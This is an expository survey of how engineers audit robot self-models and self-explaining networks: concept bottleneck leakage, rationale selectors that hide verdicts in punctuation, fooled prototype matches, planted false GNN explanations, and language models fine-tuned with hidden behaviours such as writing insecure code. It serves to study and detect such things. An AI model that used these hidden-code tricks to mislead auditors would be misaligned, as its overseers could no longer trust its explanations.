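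The engineers can tell the two faults apart by also measuring the position of the forearm's midpoint. A bend at the midpoint leaves it in place, whereas the sensor fault shifts it by 0.9 cm. The engineers can make this comparison with a model of the whole body, but not with a model of the gripper alone. An independent angle sensor would also distinguish the faults.

Feedback during a task can hide a self-model's errors too. Kwiatkowski and Lipson's arm had to pick up objects and drop them into a container. Evarts reports that it succeeded every time when it could recalibrate its position between steps, but 44% of the time when it relied on the same self-model without any feedback. A tester who saw only the first result could easily have thought the self-model was far more accurate than it was.

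Both camera-based studies split their data at random, so the test poses were new but came from the same range of movement as the training poses. The results are therefore weak evidence of how accurate the models are in parts of the workspace that the arm has never entered. In a task where the gripper had to touch a ball, Chen and colleagues plotted the error in each trial against the trial's distance from the nearest training example. The error grew much larger with distance for a network trained only to predict the gripper's position, while the network that had first learned the whole body remained far more accurate. A stricter test would withhold a whole region from training, such as every pose with the elbow turned beyond 90°. The wrong model with two 25 cm links would pass any test that kept the elbow straight.

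### Recovering without correcting the self-model

A damaged robot may not need an accurate self-model to get moving again. In *Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm*, Koos, Cully and Mouret (2013) argued that the method of Bongard and colleagues spends time on parts of the body that may not matter for the task, and that it needs a great deal of computing. The method also has no protection against the "reality gap", the tendency of gaits that work in simulation to fail on the real robot.

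Their alternative, T-Resilience, does use a self-model, but it is a simulation of the undamaged six-legged robot that the program never updates. The program searches this simulation for fast gaits and occasionally tries one on the real robot for three seconds. The difference between the predicted and actual distance shows how far the simulation can be trusted for that gait. From 25 such tests, the program learns to estimate this difference for untested gaits, using the pattern in which the feet touch the ground. It then looks for gaits that are fast and that the simulation is likely to predict accurately. If a leg is missing, gaits that depend on it do badly in the tests, so the search moves away from them.

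The team tested the method on the intact robot and on five kinds of damage, from one leg without power to two missing legs. With the standard gait, the intact robot walked 78 cm in three seconds, and the damaged robot walked no more than 26 cm. T-Resilience took about 20 minutes to find gaits that typically carried the damaged robot 30 to 65 cm. After the same number of tests, its gaits were at least 1.4 times as fast as those found by two methods that use no self-model and adjust the gait by trial and error, though for the loss of a hind leg the difference from one of these methods was not statistically significant. The team's own version of the method of Bongard and colleagues found no working gait, partly because its models often had the wrong shape and partly because of the reality gap.

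This comparison calls for caution because each method ran only five times per condition, and the rival method was reimplemented on a robot with 18 motors, while the original robot had eight. Still, it shows that a robot can walk well on five legs when its self-model has six, so walking well doesn't show that a robot's self-model is accurate.

The outdated model also served as what Koos and colleagues call a "credibility check" on the robot's sensors. The robot used its own camera to estimate how far it had walked, and one of the trial-and-error methods found gaits that made this estimate much too high. T-Resilience avoided such gaits because the estimate did not match the simulation. Koos and colleagues accept that a better self-model would improve the method. When the robot lost a hind leg, about half of the test gaits tipped it over, and they suggest updating the model in such cases.

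Antoine Cully and colleagues later did most of the search before the robot was put to work. They computed a large map of gaits for the intact robot, with the predicted performance of each. A damaged robot tries gaits from the map and revises the predictions as it goes. The gaits range from classic six-legged walking to more unexpected ways of moving, according to *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Nature cover)*, from the French computer-science laboratory LORIA. Kriegman, Walker and colleagues (2019) point out in *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots* that this method relies on something else to detect the damage.

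Kriegman and colleagues changed the body of a soft four-legged robot, made of 140 inflatable cubes, and kept its control program the same. In simulation, they cut off anything from half a leg to three quarters of the body, then searched for a new resting shape that would let the old control program move what was left. Across nine kinds of damage, this never did worse than learning a new control program, and it often did better. The robot needed no self-model of its own only because the experimenters supplied one, by running the search on a simulated body that already had the right parts missing. A real robot would have to find out which parts were missing or try out shapes physically.

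Some tasks, such as sensing force through a soft body, require an updated self-model. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a soft wrist from six plastic lattice tubes that lengthen or shorten when motors twist them. A camera inside the wrist records how it deforms, and a learned model uses the deformation to estimate the force on the wrist. A cut changes a tube's stiffness, which makes the estimates wrong.

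The lattice makes damage easier to describe, because each tube consists of separate struts. The engineers listed 54 possible cuts and burns and trained a network on about six hours of recordings from intact and damaged tubes. After new damage, a program leaves the network unchanged and combines its predictions for 30 representative states of damage, choosing the weights that best fit some newly measured forces. For one tube, this took 37 seconds, including 30 seconds of data collection, and reduced the squared error by 87% on average.

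To check the whole wrist, Avtges and colleagues put it through a series of cuts, burns and repairs. They fitted the model separately to each of five conditions and tested each fit on data from all five. The fit made for the wrist's current condition had 49% less error on average than fits made for the other conditions. This comparison is a good control for any relearned self-model because it shows whether the new model suits the present body in particular or is just better overall.

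The wrist also had to guide a robot arm along a curved surface by touch. It kept contact for 85% of the path both when intact and after damage and adaptation, but without adaptation it failed before reaching the end. As the team says, this task needs only readings that point the right way and rise and fall with the true force, so the result doesn't show that the readings are correct in newtons. The fitted mix doesn't work as a diagnosis either. When the team glued cut tubes back together, every strut was whole again, but the fitted mix differed clearly from the one for undamaged tubes because the glue had changed the tubes' stiffness. The model had adapted to this change without identifying its cause.

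## Auditing networks that decide through named concepts

A tester can measure a robot's body from outside, but an explanation of a decision concerns a process inside the network. Some engineers have tried to avoid this problem by building in a layer that computes a list of named features, such as "curved beak" or "red wing". The network then computes its answer from that list, so the list is supposed to be a faithful explanation of the decision.

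An auditor can inspect the step from the list of named concepts to the answer. But an ordinary network produces the list, and the number it labels "curved beak" may depend on things other than beaks, or not on beaks at all.

### Two designs and what they guarantee

David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola introduced the self-explaining neural network in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). In its simplest form, the output is a weighted sum of *k* concepts:

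f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here x is the input, each h(x) is the strength of one concept in it, and each θ(x) is that concept's weight. A second part of the network computes new weights for every input, whereas ordinary linear regression keeps them fixed. The explanation of a decision is the list of products θ(x)h(x), one for each concept.

The products always add up to the output, but this alone guarantees very little. Any network can be put in the required form by calling its output θ₁(x) and giving it a single concept h₁(x) that always equals 1, but the resulting explanation is uninformative.

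The design therefore includes a stability penalty. When the input changes slightly, the output can change because the concepts change or because the weights do:

∇f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)∇hᵢ(x) + Σ hᵢ(x)∇θᵢ(x)

The symbol ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the input. The penalty is the size of the difference between ∇f(x) and the first sum. This difference is the second sum, so the penalty equals the second sum's size. If training brings the penalty close to zero, the weights act almost like fixed weights for inputs near x. In the empty example, the concept never changes, so the penalty equals the size of ∇f(x) and is zero only if the output does not respond to the input.

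The penalty competes with accuracy during training, so stability is approximate. The penalty also does not constrain what the concepts mean. In the 2018 design, the network learns the concepts during training, and people interpret each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues chose the concept names in advance. People label each training image with its concepts as well as its class. One network predicts a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, and a second network, often a single layer of weights, predicts the class from those scores. Two images with the same scores therefore always get the same answer, and a tester can find a score's exact effect by overwriting it, but a score may not measure the concept it is named after.

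*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes the three ways Koh's team trained the two parts. In independent training, the second part learns from the human concept labels. In sequential training, the first part finishes training, and the second part then learns from its concept scores. In joint training, both parts learn together, so errors in the final answer also change the concept scores.

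### How a score can carry more than its name

Leakage is information that an explanation's named parts carry but their names don't describe. Suppose a network distinguishes two equally common species of bird with a single concept, "curved beak". Both species have curved beaks, so a network that used only that fact would be right half the time. But this network's first part gives species A a "curved beak" score of 0.9 and species B a score of 0.8. The second part computes 100 × (score − 0.85) and turns the result into a probability with the standard logistic function.

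| | Species A | Species B |
|---|---|---|
| Curved beak present? | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 100 × (score − 0.85) | 5 | −5 |
| Probability of species A | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| The same after rounding the score to 1 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The network classifies every species and beak shape correctly, but it gives the same explanation, "curved beak", for both answers, so that explanation cannot be the reason for either. The answer depends on a gap of 0.1 that is unrelated to the shape of the beak.

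Joint training encourages such gaps because they reduce errors in the final answer, but they also arise without it. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset of points in four clusters, at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept was whether a point belonged to the upper two clusters, and the classes alternated from one cluster to the next, so knowing the concept did not help predict the class. A network trained only on the concept still tends to give higher points higher scores, which keeps the four clusters apart. A simple classifier got the class right 85.6% of the time from these soft scores, but 49.5% of the time from hard scores, which are rounded to 0 or 1.

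### Concept accuracy

The usual first check compares the scores with human labels. Most of this work uses Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Koh's team reduced its 312 attributes to 112 and used majority voting to give every photograph of a species the same concept labels.

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary bottleneck model that matched these species labels 94.8% of the time. The labels agree with the original notes on each photograph only about 82% of the time. If a branch hides a bird's tail, for example, the species label still lists the tail's pattern. A network could score 100% by recognising the species and looking up its concepts in a table.

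Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% only by predicting concepts from cues to the species. The exact threshold is doubtful, because a single crowd worker annotated each photograph and sometimes ticked attributes of parts that were out of view. A perfect observer might therefore agree with the species labels more often than the workers did. But agreement rose only to 84% when the comparison was restricted to the annotations workers were surest of, so their uncertainty doesn't explain much of the gap.

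When trained on the notes for individual photographs, the same kind of model had a concept accuracy of 80.2% but an AUROC of only 0.64. AUROC is the chance that a photograph with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when most concepts are absent from most photographs, so a tester should report both figures.

The team also tested how well classifiers could identify species from the concepts alone. Given only the human notes for each photograph, the best of three kinds of classifier was correct 37.5% of the time. Reported accuracies for bottleneck models are commonly above 70%. Noise in the notes accounts for some of the difference, and a model's concept score can legitimately record degrees that a yes-or-no label omits, but a gap this large needs further explanation.

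### Correcting concepts by hand

In a concept intervention, a tester replaces a predicted concept score with the true value, and the network recomputes its answer. This resembles the swaps described earlier but doesn't require searching for an alignment. If the answers improve as the tester corrects more concepts, the second part of the network is using the concepts in roughly the intended way.

The two-species network fails this test. If a user confirms that a bird of species B has a curved beak and sets the score to 1, the network's answer changes from correct to wrong.

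Passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test replaces the scores the network would have computed itself. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained an ordinary image classifier without ever penalising it for wrong concept scores. During training, the program overwrote 22 of the network's neurons with true concept values and penalised errors in the resulting answers. Correcting those neurons later improved the network's answers. Uncorrected, the neurons ranked photographs with the relevant concept above those without it 81% of the time, which is far better than chance but well below the 94% of a model trained on the concepts directly.

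### Hard scores, soft scores and hidden paths

A tester can also fit a new probe that predicts the class from the concept scores alone, and another that uses the scores rounded to yes or no. If the first probe does worse than the network, the network may be using information that the displayed scores lack. If the second does worse than the first, the exact scores carry information that rounding removes.

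Saralajew and colleagues did this for an ordinary bottleneck model and for a concept embedding model. A concept embedding model represents each concept by a vector of numbers and shows the user one score for it, but predicts the class from the vectors.

| Concept labels in training | Model | Network's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per species | Ordinary bottleneck | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
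| Per species | Concept embedding | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Per photograph | Ordinary bottleneck | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Per photograph | Concept embedding | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

When each photograph had its own labels, the embedding model was 15 points more accurate than its displayed scores could explain. A probe on the hidden vectors recovered the missing accuracy, reaching 68.6%. The ordinary model's gaps were small, and the team says they may be partly due to differences in how the network and the probe were trained.

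Rounding does not completely prevent leakage. Lockhart and colleagues had argued that it would, because they thought leakage came only from soft scores. In the first two rows, rounding lowers performance by less than one point, because 112 yes-or-no answers are more than enough to identify one of 200 species. If a network infers all its concepts from the species, the rounded answers will still encode the species.

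### Editing irrelevant parts of the image

None of these checks shows which part of a photograph produced a score. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested this by changing regions that should not matter to a concept. They used three kinds of change:

- An adversarial search alters pixels outside the relevant region to move the score as far as possible.
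- A substitution replaces the image with another real one that has the same value for the concept.
- A mask blacks out either the relevant region or one that belongs to a different concept.

The first experiments used simple images in which each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the others. Networks with three to seven layers all learned the task perfectly. But the adversarial search still moved their concept scores, which range from 0 to 1, by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer networks.

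A seven-layer network did better when tested with masks. Blacking out the relevant shape changed its score by 0.50, compared with 0.05 for another shape. The network apparently relied on the right shape under simple edits, and only a deliberate search found pixel patterns elsewhere in the image that could override it. Such patterns may never occur in practice, so the adversarial result matters most where someone has a motive to manipulate the images.

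The masking result was worse on bird photographs, where hiding the relevant part changed the score by 0.113 on average and hiding an irrelevant part changed it by 0.107. The network could still predict the colour of a hidden tail, presumably from the head and body.

For a concept embedding model, the two figures were 0.035 and 0.034. Raman and colleagues consider such newer designs promising, partly because the adversarial search moved their scores less on the images of shapes. That seems generous, because a score that hardly changes when the tail disappears is not a good report on the tail, however little it responds to everything else. Saralajew and colleagues found the same problem when they blurred parts of images. Blurring the relevant part lowered an embedding model's score by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than blurring a random area. Yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4%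 of cases, and a user watching the scores would not have seen why.

Saralajew and colleagues then built networks that compute each concept score from one small square of the image. They trained these networks on concepts alone and used a probe to measure how much information the scores contained about the species.

| Area behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
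| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Most of the species information in the first row therefore seems to come from outside any small patch. The team says the comparison isn't exact because the first network also differs from the others in design.

Small patches show where each score comes from, but that can still be the wrong place. With labels per species, the patch behind the score was close to the correct body part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The network was inferring wings and tails from the head, which is the best clue to the species. With labels per photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, but only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

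### Measuring leakage in bits

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information that the predicted concepts ĉ give about the class y when the true concepts c are already known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the class, measured in bits. In the two-species example, the true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty and the scores remove all of it, so the leakage is one bit. For a real network, the tester trains one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. Each classifier's average of −log(probability given to the right class) estimates the corresponding H, and the difference between the two averages estimates the leakage.

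Makonnen and colleagues checked the measure on artificial data with leakage set at 30 levels. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage did, but their quality depended on the type of classifier. Gradient-boosted decision trees were the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative values, although true leakage cannot be negative. The team also trained some bottleneck models on artificial data, but has not tried the measure on real data.

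With the standard CUB labels, this measure of leakage is always zero, whatever the network does. Those labels give each species a unique list of concepts, so the true concepts determine the species and H(y | c) is zero. A tester would need separate concept labels for each photograph, or a set of concepts too small to identify the species.

Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a measure that scores each concept separately:

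leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

This is the extra information that the predicted concept gives about the class, as a share of the total uncertainty. It avoids the trap, but losses and gains can cancel out. If a score loses half a bit that the true concept would have supplied and gains half a bit from the background, the result is zero.

### Whether leakage is always a fault

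Espinosa Zarlenga argues that efforts to prevent leakage have gone too far. Nobody can list every useful concept in advance, and a strict bottleneck cannot recover what the list omits. For example, if the list omits "scales", a model will struggle to recognise reptiles.

The paper's main example uses only 22 of the CUB concepts. A strict, independently trained model reached 47.6% accuracy. A hybrid model with 500 additional unnamed activations reached 73.3%, and its concept scores were almost as good, with an AUROC of 0.937 against 0.939. Its training included an extra penalty for errors it made after all 22 scores were replaced with their true values. With this penalty, correcting concepts improved its answers. For each species, the hybrid and strict models shared an average of 4.3 of their five largest weights, compared with 4.5 for two strict models with different random starting points.

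The practical argument is strong, since the strict model gets more than half of the birds wrong. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The hybrid's 22 scores may faithfully explain part of the decision, but they are a false explanation if a user takes them for the whole. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage is harmless, and ask testers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

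Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. The unnamed activations must hold whatever the image reveals about the class beyond the named concepts, and the information about each concept must sit in the part that a user overwrites. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, proves that correcting a model's concepts can increase its expected error by any amount even when the model meets the second condition exactly and the first as closely as one likes.

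For example, a network might regularly mistake the brown wings of young gulls for grey, while its unnamed activations encode that the bird is young. The second part of the network would then learn that "grey wings" together with "young" means a herring gull. If a user corrects the wings to brown, the second part receives a combination that never occurred in training.

In practice, people will correct only a few concepts. Verghese and colleagues tested this with 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts, correcting the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, the average error was lower after all 50 corrections than before any, but in 91.2% of the orders it rose above its starting value at some point. The rises were small. The largest averaged 0.0054 in the units of the training error, whereas correcting every concept in models without the penalty raised the error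 by 0.0198. These are averages over many photographs, so the harm to a single decision could be much larger.

### What the remedies cost

Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for any single correction that makes the answer worse. The largest rise fell to 0.0004, and the share of orders with a harmful stage also fell, but only to 51.4%. Species accuracy hardly changed, at 78.1% compared with 77.9% for models with neither penalty, while the squared error of the concept scores rose slightly, from 0.141 to 0.146.

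Rounding concept scores can greatly reduce accuracy when uncertainty about a concept is itself a clue to the class. On an artificial dataset of this kind, Lockhart and colleagues measured 99.7% accuracy with unrounded scores and 51.9% with rounded ones. To recover the lost accuracy, they ran the concept network many times with random neurons switched off, rounded the score each time, and averaged the results. This raised accuracy to 95.2%. On the dataset with four clusters, accuracy stayed at chance, as it should. They did not test the method on photographs.

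Moreau and colleagues instead add their leakage measure to the training penalty, in a squared form that also discourages scores from losing information. They report a better balance of accuracy and leakage than competing methods. The concept labels in their data came from automatic similarity scores rather than from people.

The remedies that make a score depend on visible evidence reduce accuracy the most. In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, replacing labels for each species with labels for each photograph lowered the ordinary bottleneck model's accuracy from 72.6% to 58.2%. With both labels for each photograph and patches of 33 × 33 pixels, a probe on the scores identified only 25.2% of the birds.

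## Auditing networks that decide from selected evidence or stored examples

A concept network can mislead because a score may not measure the concept it is named after. Some other designs explain a decision without naming concepts, by showing a few words of the text, part of a graph, or a patch of a training photograph that resembles the new one. A reader can look at this evidence directly, but an auditor still has to find out what information the network takes from it.

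### Selected words

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split a text classifier into two networks. A selector reads the whole text and marks some of the words. A predictor receives only the marked words, called the rationale, and computes the answer from them. Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Training adjusts both networks together to reduce one cost:

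cost = (prediction − true rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The first term rewards rationales that are enough to predict the rating, the second keeps them short, and the third favours phrases over scattered words. Because each word is either selected or not, the training program tries a few random selections for each text and makes those with lower loss more likely.

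The team used beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. In 994 of these reviews, people had marked which sentences were about which aspect. For appearance, the selector picked 14% of the words, and 96.3% of the words it picked came from sentences about appearance. A network that weights words without discarding any reached 80.6%.

By design, the predictor receives only the selected words. But the selector reads every word before choosing, so its choice can carry information about the words it leaves out. The 96.3% score doesn't rule this out, because selecting a comma from the right sentence counts as much toward the score as selecting a word from "ruby red".

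### When a comma means "positive"

Suppose every review contains one comma and one full stop. The selector works out the verdict from the whole text, then marks the comma if the verdict is positive and the full stop if it is negative.

| Review | Verdict | Rationale a reader would expect | Coded rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a lovely amber colour, with a thick head. | Positive | "lovely amber colour" | "," |
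| It has a dull brown colour, with no head. | Negative | "dull brown colour" | "." |

The predictor needs only two rules, and it is right whenever the selector is right. The code also incurs a smaller penalty than a descriptive phrase. For the beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set λ₂, the penalty per switch, to twice λ₁, the penalty per word, so selecting "lovely amber colour" (three words and two switches) adds 7λ₁, while selecting the comma (one word and two switches) adds 5λ₁.

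*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this failure degeneration and reports it in trained networks. It was worst with an "introspective" selector, which first predicts the label from the full text and then chooses words to go with that prediction. For a review that called a beer cloudy and compared it to swamp water, the rationale consisted of a full stop followed by "looks", and the word "no" twice.

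### Testing what the selector left out

Training a fresh predictor on the rationales would not expose the code, because the new predictor would learn it too. An independent predictor has to learn from text that this selector did not choose, so a tester could train one on random fragments of reviews and then give it the rationales. It should do no better than chance when the rationale is a lone comma.

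*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* instead trains a separate predictor on the words that the selector left out. If the rationale holds most of the evidence, the leftover words should predict the answer poorly. The table gives results for short reviews of appearance only, with rationales of about eight words. A classifier given all the words was right 87.1% of the time.

| Selector | Accuracy from the rationale | Accuracy from the leftover words |
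|---|---|---|
| Random words | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Design of Lei and colleagues | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| Introspective | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Introspective, repaired | 85.3% | 73.6% |

Removing the introspective selector's words from the review reduced prediction accuracy less than removing random words did. The selected words can hardly have held much of the evidence, yet the predictor did almost as well with them alone as with the full text. Together, these results are strong evidence that the selected words served as a code for the predictor. High accuracy from the leftover words would be weaker evidence by itself, because a reviewer may praise a beer's looks three times and a selector that uses no code may pick only one of those mentions.

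The repair adds the test to training. A third network learns to predict the answer from the leftover words, and training penalizes the selector unless this network does worse than the main predictor by a set margin. On longer reviews covering every aspect, with 10% of the words selected, the repair raised the share of the introspective selector's words that matched human annotations from 68.4% to 85.7%, while accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.2%.

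The team also asked people to guess the verdict from only the unselected words. People guessed correctly 58.0% of the time with the repaired selector and 63.5% with the design of Lei and colleagues. A rate of 50% would mean that the selector had left out no evidence. People are useful judges here because they don't know the code.

Even so, the repair doesn't force the predictor to use the evidence it receives. A selector could mark both "lovely amber colour" and the comma, and the predictor could respond to the comma alone. The words outside the rationale would then be uninformative, so the network would pass. A tester can check for this by deleting words from the rationale and recording which deletions change the predictor's answer.

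### Stored image patches

Prototype networks explain a decision by comparison with examples. The best known is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2019). Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, describe its computation:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a grid of vectors.
2. For each stored prototype, itself a vector, the program measures the distance *d* to every vector in the grid and computes a similarity, log((*d* + 1)/(*d* + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
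3. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
4. A weighted sum of these similarities gives the score of each class.

If ε is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for an exact match and 0.7 for a distance of 1. Late in training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest vector from a patch of a training photograph of the same class. The network can then display that patch beside the matching part of the new photograph.

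By design, the class scores depend only on the similarities, and every prototype corresponds to a real patch. But the image network that produces the vectors is as opaque as any other, so two patches can have similar vectors without looking alike.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on correctly classified photographs of birds. They searched for faint noise in the patches involved in a match that would move the match to a different place. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person could not see the difference and the network still named the right species, but it now matched a stored bird's head to the new bird's stomach. The noise moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of 200 photographs for one network and 93.0% for a larger one.

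Another of their experiments needed no deliberate search, which makes it more worrying for ordinary use. They applied heavy JPEG compression to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. Networks trained on this set classified 80–82% of test photographs correctly when these were compressed in the same way, but only 45–50% of the originals. They had evidently learned to use traces of compression as a clue to the species. The explanations still showed parts of birds next to parts of birds. When the team removed the compression from a photograph, the similarities dropped sharply and other prototypes often ranked highest, although a person would see almost no change. Because the team had added the compression themselves, they had a known ground truth that a complete explanation would have revealed.

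Both problems have partial remedies. Training on images with adversarial noise reduced the search's success rate to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy on normal photographs from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, did much less harm to accuracy, but it requires someone to have thought of compression as a possible problem first. One network trained this way scored 76.3% on original photographs and 74.7% on the altered set, and its similarities became more stable, though not completely stable.

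### Selected parts of a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, like the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Self-explaining graph networks resemble rationale models. An extractor scores the nodes or edges, and a classifier predicts the answer from the high-scoring part. Some designs remove the rest, while others only reduce its weight. Only designs that remove it can give the same guarantee as rationale models that select words. As in those models, the extractor still processes the whole input.

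In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) found limitations both in self-explainable graph neural networks (GNNs) and in the measures of their faithfulness. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) showed that an explanation can score well on one faithfulness measure and badly on another. To find out which measures are reliable, a tester needs explanations known to be false.

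*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of networks that can decide correctly while presenting irrelevant evidence. In its simplest dataset, a graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, both irrelevant. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select violet for a positive graph and green for a negative one. The paper proves that five published designs can reach the best possible accuracy with such codes, as long as every graph contains one irrelevant node like these for each class. Swapping the two colours works equally well, so two perfectly accurate networks could give opposite explanations.

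Giving the classifier the green node alone reveals nothing, because it received nothing else before. The tester has to change the graph and run the extractor again. Take an invented graph with three red nodes and two blue ones, for which the explanation is the green node:

| Change to the graph | Red nodes | Blue nodes | Selected | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | Green | Negative |
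| Remove all edges | 3 | 2 | Green | Negative |
| Remove everything except the green node | 0 | 0 | Green | Negative |
| Remove two red nodes | 1 | 2 | Violet | Positive |

Only the last change, removing red nodes, exposes the code, because it would make no difference if the green node were sufficient for the answer. The usual tests delete edges or everything outside the explanation, and neither exposes the code. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) discusses a related check, in which the network runs again on its own explanation and the tester compares the two selections. The green node would also pass this check, because the extractor would select it again.

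Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose the extension sufficiency test (EST). The tester keeps the explanation, removes many different parts of the rest, and records the largest change in the output:

EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), over all G′ that contain R and lie within G

Here G is the graph, R is the explanation, f is the whole network, and d measures difference. There are usually too many possible G′ to try them all, so the team tried 50 for each explanation.

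To compare EST with older measures, the researchers trained three designs, called GSAT, DIR and SMGNN, to give false explanations chosen in advance. One of the four datasets turned sentences into graphs and added one comma and one full stop to each, to be used as the false explanations. GSAT learned to give these explanations almost perfectly and classified 82.6% of the sentences correctly, compared with 84.0% after normal training. The method succeeded in 11 of the 12 combinations of design and dataset, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. A company that controls the training could use it to hide its network's reliance on a protected attribute such as ethnicity.

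Several older measures flagged almost none of the planted explanations on at least one dataset, and in every such case EST flagged about half or more. Trying more removals raised EST's detection rate to about 65%, while the other measures either did not improve or levelled off at about 17%. Even the best of these tests therefore misses many deliberately false explanations.

Codes also appeared when nobody planted them. The team trained the same designs with their normal penalties, adjusted to favour small selections:

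| Data | Design | Accuracy | Explanations flagged by EST | What the network tended to select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
| Handwritten digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background pixels |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit |
| Sentences | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common words |
| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
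| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole sentence |

SMGNN appears in the table with both very bad and very good explanations, so choosing a reputable design does not protect against bad ones. The last row shows that a network can pass by selecting everything, because the tester then has nothing left to remove. A report of EST should therefore include the size of the selections. The test also misses explanations that mix real evidence with irrelevant nodes. It can reject a faithful explanation too, because a graph with pieces missing may be unlike any graph in the network's training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false alarms so that fewer users are deceived. They offer no network design that rules the codes out.

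### Used, but with another meaning

All of these explanations are part of the computation. The predictor responds to the comma, and the bird's score comes from the stored patch. These networks will therefore pass a test of whether they use their explanations, as would the network whose "curved beak" score actually separated two species.

The comma signals the selector's conclusion to the predictor but not to a reader. Auditors can test for this by writing down what a reader would infer from the explanation and checking whether it holds. If the comma were the reason for a positive verdict, changing "lovely amber colour" to "dull brown colour" and leaving the comma in place should not affect the verdict. In the coded network, however, the selector would switch to the full stop and the verdict would become negative.

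## Training in a known preference and asking the model to report it

The self-explaining networks above display something that was used to make the decision. A chatbot's explanation of why it recommended a flat is ordinary generated text, and nothing in the model's design ties that text to the recommendation. To check the explanation, a tester needs another way of knowing what the recommendation depended on.

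One way to test a model's self-reports is to compare them with a known behaviour that the tester has trained in. The tester fine-tunes the model on examples of the behaviour, without ever describing it in the training text, and then asks the model about it.

### Reporting a broad tendency

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained preferences into models and asked the models to report them. The training examples for one task offered a risky option and a safe one, with neither labeled as such, and the model learned always to pick the same kind, according to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Lindsey reports that when the researchers asked a model trained to pick risky options to describe its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". Another model, trained on code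 with security holes, could state that the code it writes is insecure, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced these results in models that anyone can download. They trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights fixed. With a minimal adapter in a single layer, the risk-trained model described itself correctly in every answer and the code model in 85% of answers. Models of a third kind, trained to steer a conversation so that the other person says a secret word, identified the word in 66% of answers when it was "ring" and 56% when it was "spring".

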